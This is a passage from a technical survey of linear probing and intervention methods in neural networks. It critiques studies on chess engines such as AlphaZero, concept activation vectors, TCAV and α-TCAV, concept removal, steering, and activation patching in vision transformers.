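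Averaging over each text probably also helped, because a French text is French at nearly every token, while many other features appear at only some tokens. If the interference were independent at each of 100 tokens, averaging would reduce its standard deviation tenfold, from 1.31 to 0.13 at 128 units. Neighbouring tokens share features, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging would not help detect a concept that appears at a single token. The experiment is good evidence that broad topics remain linearly decodable in a narrow network, but Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that they tested only coarse concepts.

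Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, probed two small chess networks trained only by self-play. One played on a 4 × 5 board and had 32 filters in each convolutional layer, while the other played on a 6 × 6 board and had 64 filters per layer and shortcuts between layers. For each of four concepts, they collected 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it from self-play games. They fitted probes with a sigmoid output, a squared-error loss and an L1 penalty of 0.01. With random labels, the probes' accuracy was at chance in every layer.

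In the 4 × 5 agent, the probes could detect a material advantage early in training, a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds and an available checkmate after about 50. They detected whether the player was in check only weakly throughout training, even though the agent had learned to play almost perfectly. In the 6 × 6 agent, the "in check" probe kept improving during training.

Hammersborg and Strümke think the most likely explanation for this result is that being in check mattered less to the smaller agent, because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is much smaller on its board. They don't attribute it to a narrow network being unable to separate the concept from random negatives. Probes could read material advantage and checkmate from the 6 × 6 agent before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to that network's larger size and its shortcuts, which carry information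 from the input through the network.

Width alone probably doesn't explain the weak "in check" result. Probes for a threat to the queen, which is also an attack on a particular piece, worked on the same layers of the 4 × 5 agent with negatives from the same games. Each layer has only 32 filters, but if it keeps the shape of the board, it outputs 32 × 20 = 640 numbers, compared with 2,304 in the larger agent. The agents differed in board, architecture and length of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of width. Retraining the 4 × 5 agent with 64 or 128 filters would be a better test.

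The L1 penalty could also have hidden a weak signal. With all weights at zero, every prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. If the loss is an average over the examples, the penalty term at the best fit can't exceed 0.25, so the absolute weights add up to at most 0.25/0.01 = 25. Suppose that being in check shifts each of many units by 0.1. Raising the score by 4, which takes the predicted probability from 12% to 88%, would require absolute weights on those units that add up to at least 40. The penalty rules this out however many units carry the signal. Refitting the probes with a weaker penalty would be an easy way to check whether it hid a signal.

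Pruning usually compresses a network by removing individual weights. The number of units stays the same, so d does not shrink and the geometric argument gives no reason to expect more interference. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the weights of a ResNet-50 and retrained it, then counted how many concepts its individual units detected. A unit detected a concept if the region where it was most active overlapped enough with the region annotators had marked for that concept. The number of concepts stayed about the same until 83% of the weights were gone, then fell gradually along with the network's accuracy.

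This suggests that pruned networks keep their concepts as long as they keep their accuracy. But the measurement was of single units, and a linear probe could give different results. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters might have other effects. That kind of pruning does make the layers narrower, as distillation into a narrower student does. Storing activations with fewer bits leaves the width unchanged but adds rounding noise, whose variance adds to that of the interference.

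None of these studies varied the width and the negatives together. The claim that narrow layers have particular trouble with random negatives therefore rests on geometry and indirect evidence, and the distillation results show that it does not hold for every concept. A direct test would train the same architecture on the same data at several widths, and fit probes at each width with random, hard and matched negatives and equal numbers of examples. Suppose that 20 other features vary among random negatives but only 5 among negatives from similar scenes. The formula then predicts these error rates:

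| Layer width | Random negatives | Negatives from similar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 26% | 10% |
| 128 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.02% | Almost 0% |

If related features cluster in narrow layers, as they did in the word models, the difference could go the other way.

### What to try when a probe fails on a small network

Matched negatives give a better concept direction than random ones. Suppose a difference-of-means probe uses 50 positives and 50 random negatives, each with 20 other active features. The difference between the averages includes interference from those features, with an expected squared length of 20/50 + 20/50 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the concept itself. The fitted direction therefore has a cosine similarity of only about 0.75 with the true one, at any layer width. With 50 perfectly matched pairs, the other features cancel and the direction is exact. In a layer of 32 units,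 this reduces the error rate on random inputs from 32% to 26%. The remaining errors come from interference in the test inputs.

Testing the probe on matched pairs avoids that limit. Both inputs in a pair have the same interference, so the positive scores higher than its own negative even when both fall on the same side of the cut-off. If the probe ranks nearly every pair correctly but does badly with a single cut-off for all inputs, the layer probably represents the concept and interference is causing the errors.

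Weakening an L1 penalty or replacing it with an L2 penalty is also worthwhile in a narrow layer. If the concept is spread evenly over a layer and the probe reads only s of the units, the error rate is about Φ(−0.5√(s/k)), which depends on the number of units read, not the layer's width. A probe that reads 32 of 1,024 units has the same 26% error rate as one that reads all of a 32-unit layer. If it reads only 8 units, its error rate is 38%. A probe on a narrow layer therefore usually needs all the units. Using them all also carries less risk of overfitting than in a wide layer, because by Cover's theorem a probe with fewer weights can memorise fewer examples.

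A non-linear probe may find a concept that the layer stores but a linear probe cannot recover. Compressed sensing theory makes this plausible, but its decoders solve for all active features together and require every feature's direction as input. A multilayer probe is trained only on the labels of a single concept, so its gain over a linear probe may be much smaller. A control task helps show whether any gain comes from the layer or from the probe's own computation.

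Finally, the researcher should report precision at the concept's real frequency, as well as accuracy on a balanced test set. In the 32-unit example, accuracy is 74%, but precision is only 2.7% when 1% of inputs contain the concept. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 2 increases precision to about 15%, but the probe then misses 90% of the inputs that contain the concept.

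## A full example with chess concepts

Many chess concepts are easy to label by rule. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero has the further advantage of having learned only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used linear probes to look for such concepts.

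AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out moves and replies. The probes apply only to the network. Its input describes the current position and the seven before it with 7,616 numbers, most of which mark where each kind of piece stands. The input passes through 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 16,384 activations, arranged as 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid that matches the board. The network then splits into a policy head, which gives each move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game.

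### Concepts as functions of the position

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. "Has the bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose handwritten evaluation formula adds up terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The researchers used each term as a concept, along with the total. They also wrote 116 simpler concepts, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

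The labels are exact only as values of Stockfish's formula. If a probe for "king safety" fails, the network may still represent king safety but weigh its parts differently from Stockfish.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing, with equal numbers of positives and negatives for yes-or-no concepts. Every version of the network received the same positions, so any difference in a probe's score between versions must come from the network. The researchers sampled positions rather than whole games, so roughly 63% of the test positions came from a game that also supplied a training position. Most of these test and training positions are many moves apart, so the overlap probably has little effect on the scores.

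### Probes and controls

For a concept c with numerical values, the probe minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot h_i + b - c_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1 + \lambda|b|$$

For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's score first passes through a sigmoid. McGrath and colleagues chose λ on the validation set and fitted a new probe for every concept, at every block and at many points during the network's million training steps. They evaluated probes for numerical concepts by r², the share of variance explained, and probes for yes-or-no concepts by twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy becomes 0.8. Both measures are 0 for a probe that has learned nothing and 1 for a perfect probe.

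One control replaced the concept with a random number for each position. Like shuffled labels, it mainly catches mistakes in the procedure. Giving each pawn structure its own random number would be closer to Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the same structures recur in many positions. The other control fitted the probe to the network's input instead of its activations. Versions of the network from the start of training also serve as an untrained baseline.

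The L1 penalty can make the input baseline too low. Each player's piece count was easy to predict from the input and from every block, but the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. This is odd because the difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum, but the penalty can explain it. If pieces are counted at their usual values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), an exact probe on the input needs a weight for every kind of piece on every square it can occupy. The absolute weights add up to 1,328 for one player and 2,656 for the difference, so even the weakest penalty, λ = 0.003, adds about 8 to the loss for the difference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, always predicting its mean gives a squared error of only 4 on average, which is a lower loss than the exact probe's. One player's count varies much more over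 a game, so the exact probe reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds.

A probe may therefore score above the input baseline only because training made the concept readable with smaller or fewer weights, even if the concept was already present in the input in linear form. McGrath and colleagues likewise conclude that later blocks encode the material difference compactly.

### Which concepts appeared, where and when

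| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Begins to rise after 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps on |
| Can capture the opponent's queen | Rises over the early blocks to a high score |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms | Peak in an early block of the trained network, then fall sharply |
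| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Low even at its best |

Many concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 training steps, during the same period that AlphaZero settled on standard openings. A second training run gave very similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on one set of starting weights.

The gradual rise for queen captures fits the network's design. Each block contains two 3 × 3 convolutions, and each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so early blocks can detect a capture only at short range. An analysis that broke the activations into recurring patterns, without using concept labels, supports this. One pattern in the first block marked diagonal moves of up to three squares.

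McGrath and colleagues infer from the mate-threat result that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probe shows that the network's processing makes such threats easier to read from its activations. But the negatives were positions from the same games, and probably few of them had a king as exposed as in the positives, so a probe could score well by detecting exposed kings and nearby attackers. A better test of look-ahead would use pairs of positions that differ only in whether one defender can stop the mate.

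The fall in later blocks for threats and imbalance also has several possible explanations. The network may use the information and then discard it, or encode it non-linearly. It may also spread it over more units, which the L1 penalty makes the probe less likely to use. Refitting with an L2 penalty would help separate the last explanation from the other two. A researcher who probed only the final block would have missed these concepts.

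McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression in the other direction, predicting the value head's output from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here c is a vector of concept values. With only piece counts as concepts, the weights approached the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps. With six of Stockfish's terms as concepts, material had a clear weight from 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility had one from 32,000. So the network's evaluations began to correlate with these concepts at about the time probes could find them. This doesn't show that the value head uses the directions the probes found.

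### What the worst predictions had in common

The researchers examined the 15 test positions (0.05% of the test set) where one probe made its largest errors. This probe predicted Stockfish's total score from the tenth block of the fully trained network. In 12 of the 15, it scored the position as more favourable to White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often without losing anything in return.

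The two programs' search methods explain the disagreement. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take pending captures into account. The probe was trained to match Stockfish, so allowing for the capture increased its error. It allowed for the capture anyway, which suggests that the evaluation most easily read from the tenth block already includes it. The researchers found this in the first combination of concept, block and training step they tried, which makes a chance finding less likely.

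An r² below 1 can thus mean that the network's concept differs slightly from the one in the labels, or it can result from the probe's own limitations. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a channel that marks the square of the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. An L1 probe might put weight only on the squares where such captures are common and miss the others. They also warn that testing on held-out positions cannot rule out that the probe is using a feature that is only correlated with the concept. Their results support the claim that training made many human-defined quantities easier to read from the network's activations, which is weaker than the claim that AlphaZero has the concepts.

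### Concept vectors from rankings

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, found concept directions in AlphaZero by asking only that positives score at least as high as negatives:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot h^+ \ge v\cdot h^- \ \text{ for every positive } h^+ \text{ and negative } h^-$$

This problem is convex, but as printed its solution is v = 0, which satisfies every constraint and has an L1 norm of zero. An implementation needs a margin, such as v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻ + 1. The constraints can then hold only if a single threshold on v · h separates all the positives from all the negatives, so the method is an SVM with an L1 penalty that allows no training errors. In a layer this wide, almost any small training set can be separated this way.

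The useful measure is therefore how often the constraint holds on new positions. Counted over pairs, this share is the AUROC, so chance is 50%. Schut and colleagues tested it on concepts with known labels:

| Concepts | Last layer before the heads | Value head, first layer | Policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Stockfish's terms | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Strategic themes | 92% | 92% | 90% |
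| Openings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For pieces, about ten training examples were often enough to recover a direction. The scores for pieces and openings give little evidence about what the network computes, because both are already easy to read from the input. The strategic themes are more informative. They come from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles with 100 positions for each theme, where the right move applies that theme.

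Schut and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect play. They changed the activations to

$$\tilde h = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

and counted how often AlphaZero's preferred move solved the puzzle. Amplifying a theme's direction could raise this share, and directions that ranked new positions better gave larger gains. This is better evidence that the network uses the concept than any probe score. But the best value of β was 0.01. With α = 0.5, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains, so most of the change is shrinkage. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length would show how much the concept contributes. The link between ranking quality and puzzle gains suggests that it contributes something.

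The method's main purpose was to find concepts that have no human name. For these concepts, the positive examples came from lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected, and the negative examples came from lines it rejected. After studying examples of such concepts, four grandmasters scored 6 to 42 percentage points higher on new puzzles. Each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one more correct answer, and practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the other gains.

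### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studies a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. The model has 18 layers of width 1,024, and its input is a position written as text, followed by a move. The paper tests the model's concepts on classical chess and on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces and so makes memorised openings useless. The classical positions came from the Strategic Test Suite. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the kingside, and pawn advances on the queenside.

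The researchers compared three probes:

- The **concept vector** uses a softened version of the ranking method and reads only the token for the network's chosen move.
- **Logistic regression** with an L1 penalty reads the same token.
- A **small neural network** reads all 79 tokens. It first combines them with one weight per token, which is the same for all 1,024 units.

These are the accuracies averaged over the six concepts:

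| Probe | Trained and tested on classical | Trained on classical, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

The concept vector's lead may come from how it is scored. It has no cut-off, so its score is probably the percentage of pairs it orders correctly. Logistic regression with 76.5% accuracy would order about 85% of pairs correctly if its scores are Gaussian. The loss as printed also has its minimum at v = 0, so the fitted direction depends on where training starts and stops.

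Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10–20% on Chess960 and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their results, the drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with a mean of 7.6, and only four of the 18 exceed 10 points. Accuracy measured on 40 positives and 40 negatives has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the individual drops could be noise. The average drop is probably real, since accuracy fell for every concept and probe.

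Memorised openings are only one possible explanation for the result. If the probes had learned directions tied to standard openings, training them on Chess960 should have helped, but it made both linear probes slightly worse. That comparison is unfair, though, because five-fold cross-validation left only 32 Chess960 positives per concept for training, against about 80 classical ones. Training on 32 classical positives would make it fair. The choice of token also matters, because the labels for the classical puzzles describe the right move, while the probes read the move the network chose. The network plays Chess960 much worse, so it may more often have chosen a move there that had nothing to do with the concept.

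The broader claim is that human concepts fade with depth. Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and accuracy fell from 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% in layer 15. The fall also occurred on classical positions, so standard openings can't explain it, but the move itself might. Knowing that a pawn moved from f4 to f5 is nearly enough to identify the concept "advance of the kingside pawns", and an early layer probably encodes clearly which move the token stands for. A probe given only the move would show how much of the early accuracy comes from this, but the study has no such input baseline.

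The concept could also still be present at layer 15 in a form that these probes cannot detect. Two probes do not use the other 78 tokens, where the information may remain. The third cannot read different units at different squares, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about non-linear encoding. A better test would fit linear and multilayer probes to the chosen-move token and to the board tokens separately, with a control task for each.

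Results from other chess networks don't support a general rule. On the same test suite, Schut and colleagues' directions for strategic themes ranked 92% of new examples correctly at AlphaZero's last shared layer and 90% in the policy head. McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts fade while others, such as mate threats, become clearer.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) also found that a network's late layers can depend on something close to a human concept. It studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers converted each layer's activations into move probabilities and calculated how the favoured moves would change Stockfish's terms. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player's own king safer. When the researchers shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the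 network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. These results do not contradict the falling curves, because the study measured moves rather than probe accuracy.

The Chess960 study therefore supports only the conclusion that, in one transformer, six strategic labels were harder to read linearly from the chosen move's token at layer 15 than at layers 2 and 5.

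### Editing the board in a chess transformer

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a January 2026 preprint, tested whether probe directions can change what a network does. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on move lists from 94 million online games and fitted linear probes to predict the piece on each square. They used separate probes for each phase of a move, which avoided the problem with "black" and "white" labels in Othello-GPT.

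The researchers compared these probes with two kinds based on sparse autoencoders, which had 12,288 features for a layer's 768 activations. One was a linear probe trained on the features, and the other was a difference of the features' means. For each edit, they subtracted the direction for the piece the network was about to move, on the square where it stood. They then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone.

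| Edit | Probability on legal moves without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Sparse-autoencoder probes | About 41% |
| Linear probe | 88.8% |

The preprint calls the 41% a success rate, but the network scores the same without any edit, because it already gives some probability to moves by other pieces. So the autoencoder edits did almost nothing. All the edits had the same length relative to the activations, and stronger autoencoder edits might have done more. But length alone does not explain the linear probe's effect, because random vectors of equal length left the network's top move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the linear edits.

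The main measure can't distinguish a network that treats the piece as gone from one that merely avoids moving it. One example from the preprint separates these cases better. After 1. e4 d5, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn on d5. The researchers edited four squares so that this pawn stood on e5 instead, which left White's e4 pawn with no legal move. Although they did not edit e4 itself, the network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. It had apparently computed which moves the changed board allowed. Testing many edits that block a piece without changing its own square would show how general the effect is.

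The probes classified the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but the edits worked best at layers 3 to 7 and became less effective in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that by those deeper layers the network has already used the board to choose its move. Editing a concept can therefore work poorly at a layer where a probe reads it accurately.

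## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A linear probe may detect a concept in activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two units, and the next step computes every output class's logit (its score before the softmax) from the first unit alone. If the second unit is 1 for photographs with a car and 0 otherwise, a probe on this layer can always identify cars, yet changing that unit has no effect on the output. More generally, if the output depends on the layer's activations h only through u · h, moving h by δ along a direction v changes u · h by δ(u · v). This change is zero when v is perpendicular to u, and most directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular to u.

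A network's activations can contain information that later layers don't use. An earlier layer may have used it, and in a transformer the residual stream passes it on unless some component cancels it. The information may also be a by-product of other computations, like the exclusive-ors that probes can read in LLaMA, or it may correlate with a different property that the network does use.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish association from causal effect with the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe establishes an association between the activations h and whether the model refuses, y, meaning that p(y | h) ≠ p(y). An intervention compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h̃ and runs the later layers. The association could exist because an earlier layer encodes something else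 that affects both h and the refusal. An intervention rules this out, but only for the prompts and edits the researcher tried.

### Three tests and what each can miss

Researchers commonly test whether a network uses a concept direction by computing the gradient of the output along it, removing it from the activations, or adding more of it. The gradient is the weakest test because it only predicts the effect of a tiny change, whereas researchers test removal and addition by running the network on the altered activations. Removal and addition can each detect things that the other misses.

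A few toy outputs show the differences. Let s be the concept's strength along its direction, with s = 1 for the current input.

| How the output y depends on s | Gradient | Change after removing s | Change after adding 5 to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly: y = s | 1 | −1 | +5 |
| Up to a ceiling: y = min(s, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only at abnormal strengths: y = max(0, s − 3) | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| With a backup copy t = 1: y = min(s + t, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
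| Not at all: y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only removal detects the second case. In the third, adding the concept changes the output, even though the concept has no effect on it at normal strengths. In the fourth, the network does use the concept, but all three tests give the same results as for a network that ignores it. Only removing s and t together would reveal the difference.

### The gradient along the concept direction

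Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors, also proposed a test of whether a classifier's output responds to them. If gₖ(h) is the logit of class k that the later layers compute from h, the sensitivity of image x to the concept is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{g_k(h+\epsilon v)-g_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity:

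$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) > 0]$$

For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", a score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra images. A score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. The score ignores the size of the sensitivity, so a concept that raises the zebra logit by a negligible amount for every image scores 1. An image with zero sensitivity counts the same as one with negative sensitivity. A concept at its ceiling, as in the second row of the table, would therefore score 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit for every image.

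Random directions can also get extreme scores, because the gradients for images of one class usually share a component. Suppose each gradient is a shared vector plus an individual part that points in no preferred direction, and let r be the length of the shared vector divided by the typical length of the individual part. In a wide layer, a random direction's score is then approximately Φ(rZ), where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. If r = 1, all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so 10% of random directions score below 0.05 or above 0.95, and this rises to 41% if r = 2.

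The usual safeguard, as Wenkmann and Garreau describe it, is to average the score over several fits and run a t-test to rule out random variation. But if all the fits use the same positive examples, their scores will agree even if the concept is meaningless. A stricter control replaces the positive examples with a random set of images, refits the direction as many times as for the real concept, and repeats this for many random sets. The concept's average score should be more extreme than the average scores of nearly all the random sets.

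### α-TCAV

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out a further problem, which more examples do not solve. The direction v comes from a finite sample, so for a given image the estimated sensitivity varies around its true value μ. They model it as

$$S_N \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\ \sigma^2/N)$$

where N is the number of examples used to fit the direction. The estimate is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ). If μ is 0, this probability is one half however large N is, so the image's vote remains a coin toss even as the direction itself becomes stable. All images share the same fitted direction, so their votes can flip together, and averaging over images may not help.

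Averaging over several fits reduces this variation but introduces a bias. If √N μ/σ is 2, a single fit on all the examples gives a positive vote 97.7% of the time. Splitting the same examples into ten batches makes each direction noisier, and the average vote falls to Φ(2/√10), or about 0.74.

α-TCAV replaces the yes-or-no vote with the smooth function Φ(αS), where α controls how steeply it rises from 0 to 1. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues first divide each image's sensitivity by its own standard error τᵢ. If zᵢ is the gradient for image i and Σ is the covariance of the fitted direction, then

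$$\tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma z_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

A sensitivity of zero now counts as 0.5, and one two standard errors above zero counts as 0.977. With this choice of steepness, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, if all values of μ were equally plausible beforehand. A flatter curve gives the same expected result as averaging s fits, and its variance is no larger, at least under the Gaussian model. Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend using all the examples to fit one direction.

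This is a clear improvement for borderline concepts, but the score measures confidence in the sign of the effect rather than its size. As N grows, τᵢ shrinks, so even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually scores close to 1. Reporting the average change in the logit for a step of realistic length would show how large the effect is.

### Removing the direction

If v has length 1, subtracting the projection onto it removes the direction from the activations:

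$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′. If the network relied on the direction, its output should change.

Subtracting the activations' component along one probe's direction may not remove the concept. In the two-unit example from the section on fitting, with activations (y + n, n) for a concept y = ±1 and noise n, the best classifier has the direction (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves (n + y/2, n + y/2). If the noise is standard Gaussian, a new probe can predict y from these activations 69% of the time.

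Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which removes a concept from a model's activations one direction at a time. They fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what remained until new probes could no longer detect the concept. Then they measured how much worse the language model performed its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their findings as showing that performance in ordinary probing need not correlate with importance for the task.

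However, repeated removal can also delete information other than the concept. In the two-unit example, a second removal leaves only zeros, so the noise n is lost too. If the network used n, its output would change even if it never used y. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), instead leaves (0, n), which deletes the concept in one step and keeps n. One step is enough for any concept that is either present or absent, because once both classes have the same mean activations, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that always predicts the concept's overall frequency. This is a further reason to use the difference of means for interventions when the negatives are well matched.

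In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both images and text rely on visual representations when the input is only text. They removed the direction given by the mean representation of text minus that of images. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6. The Boolean task makes this result much more informative, because general damage should have lowered accuracy on both tasks.

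They also compared the direction with random ones. In a layer of 4,096 units, a random direction contains on average only 0.02% of the squared length of the activations, so removing it hardly changes them. Removing a concept direction often takes away more, and could do more damage for that reason alone. Random controls should therefore remove the same amount of squared length from the activations, as well as having the same length themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran this stricter control on the first eight layers of Chameleon-7B. Removing the real direction hurt the navigation task by 15.2 points more than the Boolean task, while for the matched random directions the difference was −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6.

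The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of n random directions has as large an effect as the concept direction, the p-value is 1/(n + 1). This p-value is about 1% for the 101 directions that Zhang and colleagues used for Chameleon-7B, 4% for the 22 they used for several other models, and 17% for the five they used for one model.

### Adding the direction

Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations:

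$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the network uses the concept, adding αv to the activations should change the output as if the concept were more strongly present, or less strongly present if α is negative. This prediction is more specific than the one for removing the concept, which is only that the output will change, since any sufficiently damaging edit can change the output. The natural unit for α is the distance along v between the means of the positive and negative examples. A shift many times larger than this tests how the network reacts to activations it doesn't normally produce.

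In a study of gorillas, steering results agreed with those of a probe. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild et al., 2026) examined a vision transformer trained to recognise individual western lowland gorillas in 45,232 photographs. The network was trained to give images of the same animal similar representations, without labels for sex or age. Linear probes for sex still reached an AUROC of 0.91 on gorillas that neither the network nor the probe had seen in training. The probes did about as well on the network before it was trained to recognise gorillas, so their accuracy did not show whether the network used sex to recognise them.

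Nolting and colleagues steered each image's activations towards the opposite sex and let the network compute the final representation. They then found the five most similar images of other gorillas and took the most common identity among them. At α = 16, this identity switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the images. Steering with random vectors of the same length caused this switch for fewer than 4%.

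They also checked whether steering had pushed the final representations outside their normal range. They measured the distance from each unsteered image in the comparison set to its nearest neighbour, and took the 99th percentile of these distances as the limit. Fewer than 1% of the steered images exceeded it. Stronger steering seemed to have a larger effect, but it pushed nearly all representations outside the range.

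The probes for age were almost as good, with an AUROC of 0.89, but steering had a substantial effect only when many representations had left the normal range. Nolting and colleagues attribute this to the representations of gorillas in the same age class forming tighter clusters, which makes it hard to move an image from one cluster to the other without crossing a region that contains no representations. The network may still use age, but this experiment cannot establish that it does.

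Even in the result for sex, the fitted direction may represent more than sex. The researchers traced which parts of each photograph contributed to the probe's prediction and found that an infant sometimes contributed to the prediction that the adult nursing it was female. Steering along that direction may therefore partly add or remove the concept "with an infant". Well-chosen negatives, such as females without infants, are as important for an intervention as for a probe.

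Steering can also fail even when removal works. In Chameleon-7B, removing the text-minus-image direction had a large effect, but adding a fixed amount of it to every token did not reliably improve navigation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is in how the projection varies from token to token, a pattern that a constant shift doesn't contain.

### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025) found that a probe worked best in different layers from those where changing the activations most affected the network's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, they trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly on test images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier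 uses it to produce the answer.

Their intervention was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. If i is a token, and the source and target are two images with different counts, then

$$h_i^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_i^{\text{source}}$$

at one layer, and the rest of the network continues from there. For example, the source image might contain shapes A and B, and the target only A. Huang and Chang repeated this on 20 pairs of images. Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token.

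| Token and layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Low | Copying B into its empty place changes the answer from 1 to 2 |
| Object, middle | Rising, but below 90% | Copying A, which is in both images, also changes the answer from 1 to 2 |
| Object, final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final | High | Changes the answer to the source's count |

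The middle-layer result for A is surprising because the copied token shows a shape already in the target image. The token's activations must carry some information about the rest of the source image. A probe could not reliably read the exact count from such tokens, but its task was harder. It had to distinguish ten counts after training on 750 images, whereas the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. In a test with three shapes, copying the rectangle's token into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer to 2 and never to 3. The token may therefore hold a rough signal such as "there are other shapes", which a probe trained to detect it might read easily.

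The lack of effect in the final layers follows largely from the architecture. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so after the last exchange of information between tokens, nothing in the object tokens can reach the output. The object tokens still contain the count, so this is clear evidence that a very accurate probe can read information the network doesn't use from that point on.

The middle-layer CLS token is a less clear case. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still writing information from the object tokens into it. After patching, those object tokens still come from the target image and can overwrite the copied count. The network may therefore use the count in CLS and still give the target's answer, like the toy network with a backup copy. Patching the object tokens and CLS together would help distinguish this from the possibility that the network doesn't use the count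 in CLS.

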